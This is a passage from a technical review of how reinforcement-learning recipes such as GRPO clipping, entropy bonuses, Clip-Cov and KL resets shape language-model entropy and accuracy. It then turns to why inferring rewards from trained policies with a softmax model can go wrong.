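| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.663 | 0.663 | −0.030 |
| 0.824 | 0.465 | 0.356 | 0.574 | 0.000 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.278 | +0.010 |

(At 0.5 the gap can only widen, so both moves have the same effect.)

The bracket in the formula is zero when $\beta$ is 0.176 or 0.824. Chen and colleagues obtain the same bracket by treating GRPO as a natural-gradient update on a group of $G$ responses. In that case the expected change is

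$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H] \approx -\eta^2\,\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{2G}\,\big[1+(1-2\beta)\,z\big]$$

where $1-2^{1-G}$ is the chance that the group's rewards are not all equal. Unclipped updates therefore lower expected entropy when an action's probability is between 0.176 and 0.824, and raise it outside that range.

Their general formula gives a similar condition for more than two actions. Expected entropy rises if the unweighted average of $-\log\pi(a)$ over all $n$ actions exceeds the policy's entropy by more than $1 - 1/n$. This average is never below $\log n$, which is 11.9 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, so the condition holds at every position where entropy is below about 10.9. That includes practically every position in a trained language model's output. However, the approximation holds only for steps that are small compared with the probability of the rarest action, and most tokens in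 a vocabulary have almost no probability.

Chen and colleagues checked the condition for whole responses. They sampled 64 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 500 training questions and estimated that unclipped updates would raise expected entropy on 358 of the questions. This agrees with the rise they observed, but the estimate is rough because the condition depends heavily on unlikely responses, and a sample of 64 contains few of those.

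The theorem also describes only a single step. If the gap between two logits kept moving by independent steps of constant size, it would eventually move far from zero, and average entropy would fall from any starting point. So the theorem explains how entropy can rise without clipping, but doesn't predict that it will keep rising through a whole run.

The curvature effect is proportional to the square of the step size, while the clip's effect is proportional to the step size. This may be why clipping reversed the direction of the entropy change in Chen and colleagues' runs, even though it affected so few tokens.

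### The dispute over accuracy

Random rewards attracted attention because they seemed to make models better at mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by coin flips. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

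Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. Since the upper bound lets likely tokens gain more probability than unlikely ones, training on noise could strengthen the model's existing behaviors. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing code that they don't run, and the share of responses with such code rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. If responses with code are more often correct, accuracy can rise without any information from the rewards.

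Results without clipping are hard to reconcile with this. In repeated runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. At clip ranges of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, the runs that improved all ended at roughly 70% on MATH-500. Clipping may amplify habits in some setups, but accuracy can evidently improve without it.

A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, therefore built a generator of new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On those problems, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement beyond the base model's abilities. Memorization would also explain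 why the gains disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model.

Chen and colleagues reply that other models improve as well. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training on coin flips, before its gradients exploded around step 150. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test, did not make similar gains. Two problems weaken this reply. Chen and colleagues describe the Llama model's base and teacher as contaminated on MATH-500 in one passage, but write in another that nobody has reported contamination in this family. They also limited responses to 8,192 tokens, so if some correct solutions ran over that limit, the model could have raised its score just by writing shorter ones.

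Doubts about the starting scores apply to the Qwen results too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model whose reasoning has improved should beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Qwen-Math's scores depend strongly on the prompt, and Shao and colleagues left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. When the starting score is low, some of the gain may come from the model learning a suitable format.

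A fall in entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for the accuracy gains. Park and colleagues suggest that falling entropy may be what improves reasoning, since other researchers have raised scores by minimizing entropy directly. But entropy also fell in their runs on Llama and OLMo, the model families in which random rewards did little for accuracy. Chen and colleagues also saw accuracy improve while entropy rose. When they used clipping to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, entropy fell and accuracy did not reliably improve.

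Their own reward-misalignment model describes how much useful signal random rewards destroy. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. With true rewards, the correct responses' rewards minus the group average add up to $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. With coin-flip rewards, this sum averages zero, so the expected loss is the whole amount, and the loss has a variance of a quarter of that amount. In a group of 16, the expected loss is 4 with a standard deviation of 1 when 8 responses are correct, and 1.75 with a standard deviation of 0.66 when 14 are.

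This explains why accuracy fluctuates less in a model that usually gets the answer right, a difference Chen and colleagues observed between models that started near 70% and near 50%. It doesn't explain why accuracy should rise, because random rewards give correct responses no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The expected loss is also symmetric. It is 1.75 whether 2 or 14 of the 16 responses are correct, so by that measure a very weak model should do as well as a strong one.

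The observation that strong models benefit more has better support than the theoretical model used to explain it. On the AIME problems, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved steadily at first, while the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated. *Mirage or Method?* likewise finds that the results of spurious rewards depend on how well a model can already do the task, measured by its chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts.

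Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, doubt that random rewards improve reasoning at all. With random rewards, PPO and GRPO could raise or lower performance considerably. With two other algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, performance stayed flat under random rewards and improved only with true ones. They found no consistent gains from random rewards, but this does not directly contradict the earlier results, because their experiments used a fifth of the learning rate, half the batch size, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response.

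They also tested a bandit problem, which has a single decision and involves no language, so neither memorized problems nor answer formats could affect the result. GRPO favoured choices that were already likely under the starting policy, while REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, did not. Shifting probability towards likely choices lowers entropy. However, GRPO differs from REINFORCE in more than its clip, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

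*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of the gains as an open question because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Researchers disagree less about what the gains mean. The abstract of *Spurious Rewards* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 says that the large gains Qwen models get from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Entropy under random and true rewards

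The entropy finding does not depend on how this dispute ends. Researchers calculate entropy from the model's token probabilities, without an answer key, so a contaminated test or an unfairly low starting score can't produce the fall. Under coin-flip rewards, a model can become more certain without getting better at mathematics, and the clip settings alone can determine whether its entropy rises or falls.

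The fall in entropy under coin-flip rewards doesn't measure how much of the fall under true rewards the procedure causes, even when both runs start from the same model, because the rewards affect what the procedure does. Under true rewards, advantages depend on the response, so different tokens reach each clipping bound, and at different rates. GRPO also gets no signal from a prompt when all its responses get the same reward. This is common with true rewards, because the responses are often all correct or all wrong. With coin flips and groups of eight, it happens less than 1% of the time, so the noise comes from a different mix of prompts.

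Entropy can rise under random rewards and fall under true ones, as it did in Park and colleagues' runs without clip-high. Subtracting the change under random rewards from the change under true rewards would then attribute a larger fall to the true rewards than occurred. To measure how much the clip contributes under true rewards, one has to keep the rewards the same and change only the clip, as Park and colleagues did with four copies of the same partly trained model.

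## The same task under different training recipes

Experiments with random rewards show what the training procedure does when no answer is better than another. Researchers can also keep the true rewards and change only the procedure. If two runs start from the same model and get the same rewards on the same problems, every token has the same ordinary optimal value in both runs, and the same soft value at any given temperature. If the two policies still end up with very different entropies, they can't both be softmaxes of those values at the same temperature. If the recipe determines the final entropy, we can't infer the values from entropy alone.

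*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* showed that changing the clip bounds alone changed entropy under true rewards. Other recipes change the loss, the weights on particular tokens or the number of updates. Comparing recipes is only informative within a study, because different models start with different preferences and make different mistakes.

### An entropy bonus over a large vocabulary

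The simplest change is to add an entropy bonus, but its coefficient is hard to choose. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a coefficient of 0.001 reduced the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy rise continuously late in training. For Cui and colleagues, doubling the coefficient that worked made entropy explode. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* also reports that entropy exploded when it was added directly to the objective. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), who trained a family of open reasoning models, found in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that the bonus was highly sensitive to the training data as well as the coefficient.

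The size of the vocabulary helps explain why the usable range is so narrow. Suppose that one token is sensible at some position and that each of the other $V-1$ tokens is nonsense, which lowers the chance of a correct answer by $g$. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus coefficient of $\alpha$, the fixed point of the bonus gives the nonsense tokens a combined probability of

$$\frac{(V-1)\,e^{-g/\alpha}}{1+(V-1)\,e^{-g/\alpha}}$$

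For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the combined probability of the nonsense tokens reaches one-half when $g/\alpha$ is $\log V$, or about 11.9. If $g$ is 0.02, that probability is 0.03% when $\alpha$ is 0.001 and 87% when $\alpha$ is 0.002. If there were only one nonsense token, its probability at an $\alpha$ of 0.002 would be only 0.005%.

No single entropy coefficient suits every position. A stray token in the middle of a calculation may ruin the answer, but the model can often recover from one in an aside. At a coefficient of 0.001, nonsense tokens together get most of the probability wherever they lower the chance of success by less than about 1.2 percentage points. The same coefficient still leaves almost no randomness in important choices. If the model succeeds 60% of the time after one sensible token and 50% after another, the fixed point makes the first $e^{100}$ times as likely.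 A larger coefficient would preserve more randomness in such choices, but it can also make nonsense the most likely outcome at other positions.

The flooding can reinforce itself. As nonsense lowers the model's success rate, each further mistake reduces its chance of success by less, so $g$ shrinks and the nonsense tokens become even more likely. Sampling makes this worse because the gradient of the entropy term raises the probability of every rare token at each visited position, while training directly penalizes a rare token only when the model samples it.

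These calculations assume exact gradients and a separate logit for every token, and they ignore GRPO's normalization. They explain why the threshold is sharp but can't predict where it lies for a real model. He and colleagues point out one reason it can move during training. Prompts whose responses all get the same reward give GRPO no signal but still contribute to the entropy term, so the bonus gains weight relative to the reward as these prompts become more common. He and colleagues therefore leave them out of each batch.

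Rising entropy doesn't always make a model perform worse. Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with clip bounds so wide that clipping almost never occurred. When they added an entropy bonus, entropy rose rapidly, but the model averaged 46.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Without the bonus, entropy tended towards collapse and the average was 44.9%. Under ordinary clipping, the averages were 44.5% with the bonus and 44.2% without it.

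### Recipes with a target entropy

He and colleagues avoid choosing a fixed coefficient by choosing a target entropy $\delta$ instead. As Jin and colleagues write the rule, training keeps a running coefficient $c_k$ and compares the model's entropy $H_k$ with the target at every step:

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } H_k < \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \beta & \text{if } H_k < \delta \\ c_k - \beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

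Here $\beta$ is a small fixed increment. The bonus grows while entropy is too low and switches off when entropy is high enough. Because $\alpha_k$ changes during training and is often zero, an observer can't treat it as the policy's temperature.

Jin and colleagues reach a target entropy without an entropy term. Their Positive-Advantage Reweighting multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, because they consider these tokens the main cause of entropy collapse. In the entropy-guided version, $\lambda$ starts at 0, rises by 0.05 after each step on which entropy is above 0.2 and falls by 0.05 otherwise. Another version raises $\lambda$ each epoch, from 0 to 1 over training. A third keeps it at 0 for the first half of training and raises it steadily in the second.

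With both kinds of controller, the final entropy depends mostly on a number the engineers chose. The adaptive bonus ended at an entropy of 0.197 with a target of 0.2, and at 0.309 when the target was raised to 0.366. Entropy-guided reweighting ended at 0.187. The reward for a correct answer was the same in all three runs.

### Recipes that treat some tokens differently

Cui and colleagues raised both entropy and accuracy with two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which act on a small number of tokens. For each token, both methods subtract the batch averages from its log-probability and advantage, then multiply the two differences to get a covariance term. This term is large and positive for likely tokens with high advantages and unlikely tokens with low ones. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a small random selection of high-covariance tokens. KL-Cov keeps the gradients of high-covariance tokens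 but adds a KL penalty to those tokens.

In verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for an open-source training library, Cui and colleagues report average improvements over GRPO of 2.0 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for Qwen2.5-32B, based on their own evaluation. The larger model averaged 45.8% with GRPO, 47.2% with clip-higher, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the improvements over GRPO were about 15 points.

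Other groups found smaller gains, or none. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Hao and colleagues measured 45.7% for Clip-Cov and 44.4% for KL-Cov, against 44.2% for GRPO. On Qwen2.5-14B, Clip-Cov scored 41.2% and GRPO 42.9%. Jin and colleagues found no gain from Clip-Cov and a loss of 1.5 points from KL-Cov. None of these experiments repeats the original on the same model, so they don't refute it, but they show that the benefit depends on the setup.

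Hao and colleagues' own method, STEER, estimates how much each token's update will change entropy and gives less weight to tokens with larger estimated changes in either direction, down to a minimum weight of 0.7. STEER averaged 48.6% on the 7-billion-parameter model and 45.2% on the 14-billion-parameter one, the best result in both comparisons. Here too, the method's inventors ran the test, although they averaged their main results over two training runs.

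*Reasoning with Exploration* changes the advantage instead. It adds a term based on the entropy $H_t$ at the token's position:

$$\hat A_t' = \hat A_t + \min\big(\alpha H_t,\; |\hat A_t|/\kappa\big)$$

With $\kappa$ above 1, the cap prevents the extra term from turning a penalty into a reward. The gradient treats $H_t$ as a constant, so the term doesn't push entropy up as an entropy bonus would. The term is meant to encourage exploratory reasoning by giving more credit to tokens chosen under uncertainty.

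In practice the method can speed up entropy collapse. Hao and colleagues observed that once entropy had begun to decline, it fell faster than under GRPO. They explain that updates at high-entropy positions change entropy more, so increasing those updates amplifies whatever change is under way.

The formula suggests a second reason. Below the cap, the extra term depends only on the position, not on which token the model chose there, so adding it is the same as lowering the baseline. Lowering the baseline generally made entropy fall faster in Chung and colleagues' experiments. At the cap with $\kappa = 2$, advantages of 1 and −1 become 1.5 and −0.5, so rewarded tokens have three times the weight of penalized ones. Positive-Advantage Reweighting instead lowers the relative weight of rewarded tokens.

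The table compares Jin and colleagues' recipes on five mathematics benchmarks. All the runs trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with four updates per batch. The random version of Clip-Cov removes the gradient from as many tokens as Clip-Cov does, but picks them at random from those with positive advantages.

| Recipe | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Correct at least once in 64 tries |
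|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 70.9% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Reweighting by epoch | 0.052 | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Random version of Clip-Cov | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
| Entropy-guided reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.0% | 72.1% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Reweighting in two stages | 0.330 | 44.8% | 72.0% |

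The two recipes with the highest accuracy ended at entropies of 0.187 and 0.017. Four recipes ended close to 0.2, and their accuracies span the table's whole range, from 43.0% to 45.7%. We can therefore infer very little from a model's entropy about how well it solves these problems, and even less about how it values particular tokens.

### KL penalties and resets

A KL penalty also preserves entropy, and *Scaling Up RL* found it a stronger and more stable remedy than DAPO's changes or a different sampling temperature. Over a long run, however, the model moves so far from the reference model that the penalty dominates the loss and learning slows. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, this is why standard training stalls after a few hundred steps. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) therefore periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model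 in training and resets the optimizer.

He and colleagues also found that the penalty held back test scores, mainly late in training, but they dropped it altogether. The two groups' results are consistent, since both describe a penalty that becomes more restrictive as training continues.

Resets change the temperature at which one should read the final policy. Suppose that training reaches the KL-regularized target before every reset. The first phase multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and renormalizes. The second starts from the result and multiplies by the same factor again. After $n$ phases,

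$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} = \frac{n\,r(x,y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

so relative to the starting model $\pi_0$, the temperature is $\beta/n$. With a coefficient of 0.1 and five phases, it is 0.02. An observer who knew the coefficient but not about the resets would infer reward gaps five times too large. ProRL's penalty has the same gradient as GRPO's, whose target isn't exponential, so this formula doesn't describe it exactly. But the changes from each phase still multiply, and the observer still needs to know how many resets there were.

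### The number of updates per batch

He et al. tested making several updates on each batch of responses, either by splitting the batch into more parts or by going over it more than once. Both sped up entropy collapse and generally lowered test scores compared with a single update. Larger batches and more responses per prompt had only minor effects on entropy. In runs with several updates, an adaptive entropy bonus or clip-higher slowed the fall in entropy, but it was still faster than with a single update.

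They trained their final 7- and 32-billion-parameter models with a single update per batch. Before they fully understood the problem, they had trained a mathematics model with two updates per batch and adaptive entropy control, and it still performed well.

Jin and colleagues varied the number of updates for two models. The accuracies are averages over the same five mathematics benchmarks.

| Updates per batch | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: entropy | Accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: entropy | Accuracy |
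|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 0.136 | 26.0% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 0.050 | 22.3% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 0.038 | 21.4% |

Entropy fell in both models as the number of updates rose. Accuracy stayed about the same in Qwen but fell by almost five points in Llama, which matches He and colleagues' experience. More than half of Llama's drop comes from AMC 2023, a set of only 40 problems. In both models, extra updates raised the reward on the training problems, so Llama's lower test scores look like overfitting.

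Extra updates don't always lower entropy. When Jin and colleagues used clip-higher, entropy rose during training, and rose faster with more updates per batch. Extra updates seem to amplify whatever change in entropy the rest of the recipe produces.

### Six objectives compared in 2026

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 8,000 problems with six objectives. These were GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO (which uses entropy to adjust advantages) and GTPO (a GRPO variant that controls the entropy growth caused by penalizing confident responses). The final ranking by accuracy did not follow the ranking by entropy. Clip-Cov had the highest average for the smaller model and KL-Cov for the larger one.

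The rankings are not very reliable. Yu and colleagues ran each objective once and took a single answer to each question, so one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. KL-Cov led DAPO by 2.3 points in the larger model's five-benchmark average, which amounts to about four problems on the smaller tests. The experiment does show that a model can lose nearly all its entropy without an obvious loss of accuracy. GTPO's entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH-500, compared with 71.8% for GRPO and 36.0% before training.

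These scores come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Sharpening a distribution doesn't change its most likely token, so greedy accuracy doesn't measure most of what a model loses when its entropy collapses. The loss is easier to see over repeated samples. With 64 tries per problem, GTPO solved 89.6% of MATH-500 and GRPO solved 93.0%.

Yu and colleagues also grouped correct responses by solution strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, the exponential of the entropy over the groups. This number fell in every trained model, and GTPO reduced it the most at both model sizes, by about 16% and 14%. Models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems in 64 tries, but this correlation is based on only five or six models at each size.

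<br>

In the Clip-Cov run on the larger model, MATH-500 accuracy fell to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Yu and colleagues report the accuracy at step 3,600 as 60.8% in their text but 72.8% in their results table. Responses grew until they reached the length limit, and the share with a boxed final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly all responses failed, most updates had neither a reward signal nor any tokens for Clip-Cov to act on, and the model never recovered.

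Clip-Cov was stable enough to score well in Jin's and Hao's experiments, so one failed run doesn't show that it is generally unstable. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (the collection cited earlier by its subtitle, *What Broke & Why*), presents it as the solution to a series of failures. When Verma trained a search agent, entropy collapsed in the first run and exploded in the next two. Clip-higher alone was not enough in the fourth run. In the fifth, with Clip-Cov, entropy settled into a damped oscillation.

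Yu and colleagues' measurements also help locate where the link between advantages and log-probabilities breaks. They measured how much every token's logit changed between successive checkpoints and calculated the covariance of these changes with log-probability over the full vocabulary. This covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases. Jin and colleagues instead used the covariance of log-probability with advantage, and found only weak correlations with entropy changes. They suspect that AdamW's rescaling of the gradients is responsible.

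Together, the two results suggest that the entropy formula works when we know the logit changes, but that advantages predict those changes poorly. This matters for reading values from log-probabilities, which assumes that logits accumulate in proportion to advantages.

### Equal accuracy at different entropies

One objection to all these comparisons is that a recipe may change what a policy has learned as well as how random it is. The ordinary optimal values depend only on the task, but a policy's own action values also depend on what it does later. If a model can recover from a bad step, the values of its possible tokens differ less than they would for a model that can't. Two policies with different entropies could therefore both have token probabilities that accurately reflect their own action values.

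Better accuracy can also lower a model's average entropy, even if the averages for correct and wrong responses stay the same. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in wrong responses than in correct ones, even among responses to the same question. Suppose the average is 0.3 for wrong responses and 0.1 for correct ones. If a model's accuracy rises from 30% to 70%, its average entropy falls from 0.24 to 0.16 because it writes fewer wrong responses.

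To answer the objection, we need runs that differ in entropy but solve the same problems about equally well. We can't use He and colleagues' tests of multiple updates, Jin and colleagues' runs with different numbers of updates on Llama, or Cui and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-32B, because accuracy changed along with entropy in all three.

Two models with equal average scores may still have learned different things. In Jin and colleagues' Qwen experiments, raising the upper clip threshold to 0.28 gave a final entropy of 0.539, and raising the lower threshold to 0.28 gave 0.016. Both models averaged about 44%, but the first scored 5.6 points higher on AIME 2024 and 7.1 points lower on AMC 2023.

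Two other pairs match much more closely. Clip-Cov and its random version differed only in which tokens' gradients they removed, and they ended at entropies of 0.209 and 0.058. Their scores were within 2.3 points of each other on all five mathematics benchmarks, and within one point on the tests of coding and instruction following. In the second pair, which used Llama with four updates per batch, entropy-guided reweighting raised the final entropy from 0.038 to 0.195, but no score on the seven benchmarks changed by more than about 1.5 points. The average share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 64 tries was also nearly the same, at 57.4% and 57.1%.

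If token values are about equal in the two Llama models, the fivefold difference in their entropy comes from the recipe. The evidence for this is indirect, because two models can have the same scores but different value gaps at particular tokens. The accuracies and entropies again come from different checkpoints. A direct test would sample completions from both models to estimate the values of the same candidate tokens. If the values matched but the log-probability gaps differed, the recipe would be the only explanation left.

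## Inferring rewards from a PPO-trained policy with a softmax model

If two models solve the same problems equally well but have different entropies, an observer who fits the same softmax to both will infer different rewards. The same mistake can happen within a single policy when training has updated the policy more often in some states than in others.

### One temperature for two decisions

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two doors in a hallway and between two ramps at a loading dock, and the better option is worth 0.2 more than the other in both places. The robot passes through the hallway much more often, so sampled training effectively makes 40 natural-gradient updates there and only 4 at the dock, each with a step size of 0.5. Each update adds 0.1 to the log-ratio of the better option's probability to the worse one's. If the options start out equally likely, the log-ratio reaches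 4 for the doors and 0.4 for the ramps.

An observer who knows the value gap for the doors can calculate a temperature of 0.2/4, or 0.05. Using this temperature for the ramps gives a value gap of 0.02, a tenth of the true gap.

| | Doors | Ramps |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the better choice | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Log-ratio | 4 | 0.4 |
| True value gap | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Inferred gap, temperature fitted to the doors (0.05) | 0.2 | 0.02 |
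| Inferred gap, temperature fitted to the ramps (0.5) | 2 | 0.2 |

The softmax fits perfectly in both places, so the quality of the fit gives no hint of the mistake.

The inferred reward still identifies the better door and the better ramp, but it can misrank imperfect policies. On a delivery with one door and one ramp, a policy that picks the wrong door 30% of the time loses 0.06 on average, and a policy that picks the wrong ramp half the time loses 0.10. With the gaps inferred at a temperature of 0.05, these losses become 0.06 and 0.01, so the observer would choose the second policy, which is actually worse.

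### Which mistakes the theorems allow

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out when an observer with unlimited data can safely assume a behavioural model other than the one that produced the policy. It uses two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The observer of the delivery robot meets only the weaker standard.

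An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will always find the right optimal policies if the real policy gives every action nonzero probability and its most likely actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. The real policy doesn't have to be a softmax. But to also rank policies correctly, the observer's model can be wrong only about the temperature.

Since some reward always fits such a policy perfectly, any error lies in how that reward differs from the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if a combination of three changes turns one into the other:

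- multiplying every reward by the same positive constant;
- potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, for some function $\Phi$ of the state;
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

Potential shaping and moving reward between outcomes don't change a Boltzmann-rational policy, so they can't explain a difference between real and assumed behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by ten does change the policy, but it has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten, so assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward.

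The temperature may depend on the reward function, but it has to be the same in every state. If a PPO implementation divides all advantages by one standard deviation, multiplying every reward by ten leaves training unchanged. The apparent temperature, measured in units of reward, is then ten times as high, which is harmless if the policy is otherwise a softmax of the optimal values. GRPO divides by a different standard deviation for each prompt, so the temperature varies between prompts and the observer loses the guarantee about order.

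An observer who assumes soft optimality again infers the right order despite a wrong temperature, but not under any other misspecification. Skalse and Abate show that assuming the agent always acts optimally tolerates no misspecification.

The table applies these results to idealized versions of the training features described so far. The observer assumes soft optimality for the exact natural gradient and Boltzmann rationality in all other cases.

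| Feature of training | Right optimal policies guaranteed? | Right order of policies guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact natural gradient in small steps from a uniform start, with unknown training time | Yes | Yes |
| Different numbers of updates in different states | Only if the most likely actions are always the optimal ones | No |
| GRPO's division by each prompt's standard deviation | Only if the most likely actions are always the optimal ones | No |
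| Strong starting preferences, or early commitment to an inferior action | No | No |
| An entropy bonus in a task with several steps | No | No |

The entropy bonus fails even the weaker standard because its fixed point reflects the policy's own later mistakes. For the robot at the junction of two corridors, all four exits on the right give a reward of 1, but only one of the four on the left gives a reward. If that reward is 1.1 instead of 1, going left is optimal. But at a temperature of 0.5 the robot often misses that exit, so its expected reward from going left is only 0.83, and it goes right 59% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the right corridor is better.

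"No" in the table means that the inference goes wrong for some reward functions, though it may still yield a good estimate from a particular PPO-trained policy. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, so they don't directly apply to the Gaussian policies of simulated robots. But the shared noise level in those policies causes a similar problem.

### Discounts and new environments

A small error in the discount factor can harm reward inference far more than a large error in temperature. Suppose training used a discount of 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.98. Adding $0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward leaves the trained policy unchanged if it is Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal. But at a discount of 0.98, the same addition equals harmless potential shaping plus a real reward of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ for entering state $s'$. This reward can be arbitrarily large because $\Phi$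 is unrestricted.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this result. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank policies identically, to 1. If the observer assumes the wrong discount, however small the error, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5 unless actions have no effect on the next state. The same holds for any error in the observer's model of how actions change the state.

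These results are less worrying for a PPO-trained policy than for a person, because the training configuration specifies the discount. Knowing something about the reward also helps. For example, if only one transition in the task has a nonzero reward, the discount does not affect which policies are optimal.

Even a perfect behavioural model can't guarantee that an inferred reward works in a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove this in their longer article for any change in how actions affect the state. Suppose an action takes a robot to room A or room B with equal probability. The action's average reward is 0.5 whether the robot gets a reward of 1 only in room A or only in room B, so the policy is the same in both cases. If someone repairs the robot so that the action always leads to room A, the action's average reward becomes 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

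### Small errors in the behavioural model

The inferred reward can be far from correct even when the policy is almost a softmax. Skalse and Abate show that small deviations from the assumed model can cause such errors for any behavioural model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward. Suppose that one of two actions is worth 0.002 more than the other. At a temperature of 1, a softmax policy chooses them with probabilities 0.5005 and 0.4995. Shifting 0.001 of probability from the better action to the worse one would reverse the inferred ranking.

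Collapsed policies are fragile for a different reason, which is that very different log-ratios can produce nearly identical behavior. If two decisions have log-ratios of 10 and 20, the worse action has a probability below 0.00005 in both, but a softmax model makes one value gap twice as large as the other. Reading the log-probabilities directly avoids having to estimate them from sampled actions, but any distortion from training remains.

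Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They assume that the reward has a few unknown parameters $\theta$ and that the observer chooses the values that make the observed actions most likely. They do find that, with continuous actions, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and still cause a large error in $\theta$. But this demonstrator is artificial, since it departs from the model only around the exact actions that the observer happens to see.

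Their positive result requires strong log-concavity, meaning the log-probability of every action curves downward in $\theta$ by at least some $c > 0$. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most $2/c$ times the average KL divergence between the real and assumed policies in the states the demonstrator visits.

We can calculate $c$ for a single decision between two actions, with their value gap as the only parameter. The curvature is $p(1-p)/\tau^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the better action. At a temperature of 1, if the gap cannot exceed 1, the squared error is at most about 10 times the divergence. If the gap can be as large as 10, the factor rises to about 44,000. The bound therefore barely limits the error when a policy is nearly deterministic, as collapsed language models are for most tokens.

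The bound doesn't apply if the doors and ramps have separate unknown gaps. The robot's choice of door doesn't depend on the gap between the ramps, so the log-probability of that choice has no curvature with respect to the ramp gap. An observer who assumed that the gaps were equal would do better. With a temperature of 0.05 and ten times as many observations of doors as of ramps, the best single estimate is 0.14, much closer to 0.2 than the separate estimate of 0.02 for the ramps.

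This matters when interpreting the experiments by Hong and colleagues, which have a single unknown parameter. The experiment most relevant to unfinished training uses Lunar Lander, a game about landing a craft on a pad, and the unknown parameter is the pad's horizontal position. The demonstrators were policies at different stages of training, and the observer modelled them as a near-optimal policy trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm for the maximum-entropy objective. The inferred position became more accurate as the demonstrators approached that policy, and small differences in behaviour did not appear to cause large errors. This is encouraging for simple goals, but a pad's position is much easier to infer than the relative value of thousands of decisions.

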